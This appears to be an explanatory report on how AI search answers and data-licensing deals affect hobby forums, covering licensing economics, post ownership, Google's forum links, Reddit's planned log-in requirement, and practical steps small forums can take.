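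Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, so $48 million a quarter is no more than about 0.7 cents a year for each. At that rate, a hobby forum with 500,000 posts would earn about $3,600 a year, and one with 50,000 posts about $360. Either sum might help pay for hosting, but a lawyer could easily charge more to negotiate the contract. An AI company might pay more for a careful post about clock repair than for the average Reddit comment, but it would first have to decide that a small forum was worth negotiating with.

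Google also pays about a hundred publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports that Liu cites. Google invited the publishers, and their names aren't public.

Ownership is another difficulty, because members usually keep the copyright in their posts and give the forum permission to publish them. Whether the forum owner may sell the posts to an AI company depends on the forum's terms, which may have been written before anyone considered such sales. A forum could not realistically trace everyone who has posted since 2005 to ask permission. Members might also object to someone else being paid for their unpaid work, as some photographers on Unsplash seem to have done when their pictures were included in a training set.

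Small forums would have a better chance of being paid if they negotiated together. Liu suggests that publishers who do this might win payment without leaving the overviews. VerticalScope could negotiate for its 1,200 communities, and a company that sells forum software might do so for its customers. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that a right to opt out wouldn't be enough and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined the EU's copyright directive, which let publishers refuse the use of their work or demand a fee. They also predicted that publishers wouldn't use an opt-out, and Liu's evidence supports that prediction so far. But compulsory licensing would require deciding what a forum thread is worth and who should receive the money, which is much harder than doing the same for a newspaper.

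### Links that name the forum

Google could also help by sending more readers to its sources. Since May 2026, its AI answers have linked to forum discussions by name. This could help a forum even when nobody clicks, because searchers who keep seeing its name may eventually go there directly.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes other changes, including more links within the text of AI answers and previews of the linked sites. Google has also extended Preferred Sources to its AI answers, which lets people choose the websites they want to see more prominently. This should help a forum's regulars more than potential newcomers, because people can't choose a site they have never heard of.

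Google's announcement gives no figures for the extra clicks. Liu measured citations and found that those of discussion sites swung sharply in the autumn. Before August 31, on a fixed set of searches, overviews cited Reddit on 51 percent of the pages where it ranked. That share was 43 percent in the first week afterwards and 52 percent in November. Quora and Medium fell as much as Reddit or more in that first week, though neither blocks Google-Extended, so the most likely cause is a change in how Google picks its sources.

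Researchers could test the named links with a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used to hide overviews. The extension would show the forum's name to half the participants and a plain link to the rest, then count visits to forums over several months, including visits that don't start from Google.

### Reddit's log-in plan

On October 29, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would become a primarily logged-in experience. Some reports made this sound like a complete wall. Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) is one example, and Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search*, wrote that Reddit would show its content only to people who had logged in. Huffman and his chief operating officer, Jen Wong, described something narrower to Fischer:

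- Reddit will start testing the change before the end of 2026, in countries outside the United States, and extend it gradually.
- The homepage will stay open to everyone.
- People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still be able to read the page they came for.
- Reddit is still deciding what else people without an account will see.

The change could affect a group as large as the roughly 77 million people a day who used Reddit logged out in the third quarter. They made up nearly 59 percent of its daily users, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*.

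Reddit risks less money than this suggests, because more than 80 percent of its revenue comes from its app and logged-in users. It wants to target adverts better and to stop companies from copying its posts without permission. It says most of that copying happens on pages that anyone can read without an account. Its search traffic was also falling, and according to Velasco, Huffman told investors that the decline accelerated late in the third quarter. Reddit had already told investors after the previous quarter that "we're not building for drive-by traffic" (transcript, Reddit 2026).

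A beginner with a sick gecko could still find a Reddit thread through Google and read it, but might need an account to open the next thread or the members' care guide. Most people read a forum for a while before they post, and Marketplace reports that Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, warns that these readers will soon be left out. Some will sign up and may then find it easier to comment. Huffman plans to track how many sign up, but the number of first-time posters would be a better measure because a new account isn't a contribution.

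Barriers against programs that copy pages for chatbots will also tend to stop programs that copy them for public archives, because the two behave much alike. Researchers studying how a log-in requirement affects hobby communities might then find public counts of Reddit's posts harder to get just as the requirement takes effect.

Volunteer forums should be wary of following Reddit on log-ins. Huffman said in 2024 that "Reddit" was the sixth most searched word on Google in the United States, so people already know to look for it, while few people search for a clock-repair forum by name. A small forum that requires log-ins should at least do what Reddit promises and let search visitors read the thread they came for. Discord, by contrast, is making its communities more accessible to the rest of the internet, according to Velasco.

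### What a forum can do for itself

Some forums could start with a rule about AI-written replies. A ban is hard to enforce, because detectors are unreliable on short posts and even experienced members accuse the wrong people. But bans do seem to have brought more personal experience into Stack Exchange's non-technical communities.

A forum could get some of the same benefit by asking members to label AI text and to say whether they have tried the advice themselves. Saying whether they have tried it matters more, because a reader with a sick lizard mainly wants to know if anybody has kept one alive that way. The forum could also require people to answer follow-up questions in their own words, which would protect experts like the one on iNaturalist who kept having to answer pasted AI text.

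Forum owners can preserve their archives without giving everything to AI companies. A robots.txt file can set separate rules for each crawler, so a forum can admit the Internet Archive and refuse crawlers that collect training data. Owners who don't want to write these rules themselves can use a one-click option from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. Nearly two thirds of the sites in Liu's sample that block Google-Extended use this option. However, robots.txt rules are only requests, so crawlers can ignore them.

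An owner who plans to close a forum could convert its threads to static web pages, which cost very little to host even when crawlers visit often. Members could still read the answers, but nobody could correct them.

Forums can also depend less on search by giving people a reason to come back directly. The larger companies, which have marketing budgets and engineers, report some success with this. VerticalScope's direct users rose by nearly 60 percent in a year, and Reddit says the share of new app users who stayed was up 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though from a small base.

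A volunteer can run a weekly email. If 600 people subscribe and one in ten clicks each week, the forum gets about 260 visits a month. The imaginary forum with 10,000 monthly visits would recover a quarter of the 1,030 it loses to overviews, but these visitors would already have chosen to hear from it. The email could open with that week's unanswered questions, since a beginner who gets a quick reply has less reason to ask a chatbot.

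Owners could test whether the email works by sending it to a random half of new members and counting how many in each half write a post. A forum that gains 50 members a month would have 300 people in each half after a year. If 45 of those who got the email posted and 30 of those who didn't, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance. Five or six forums would need to run the same test together to get a clear answer.
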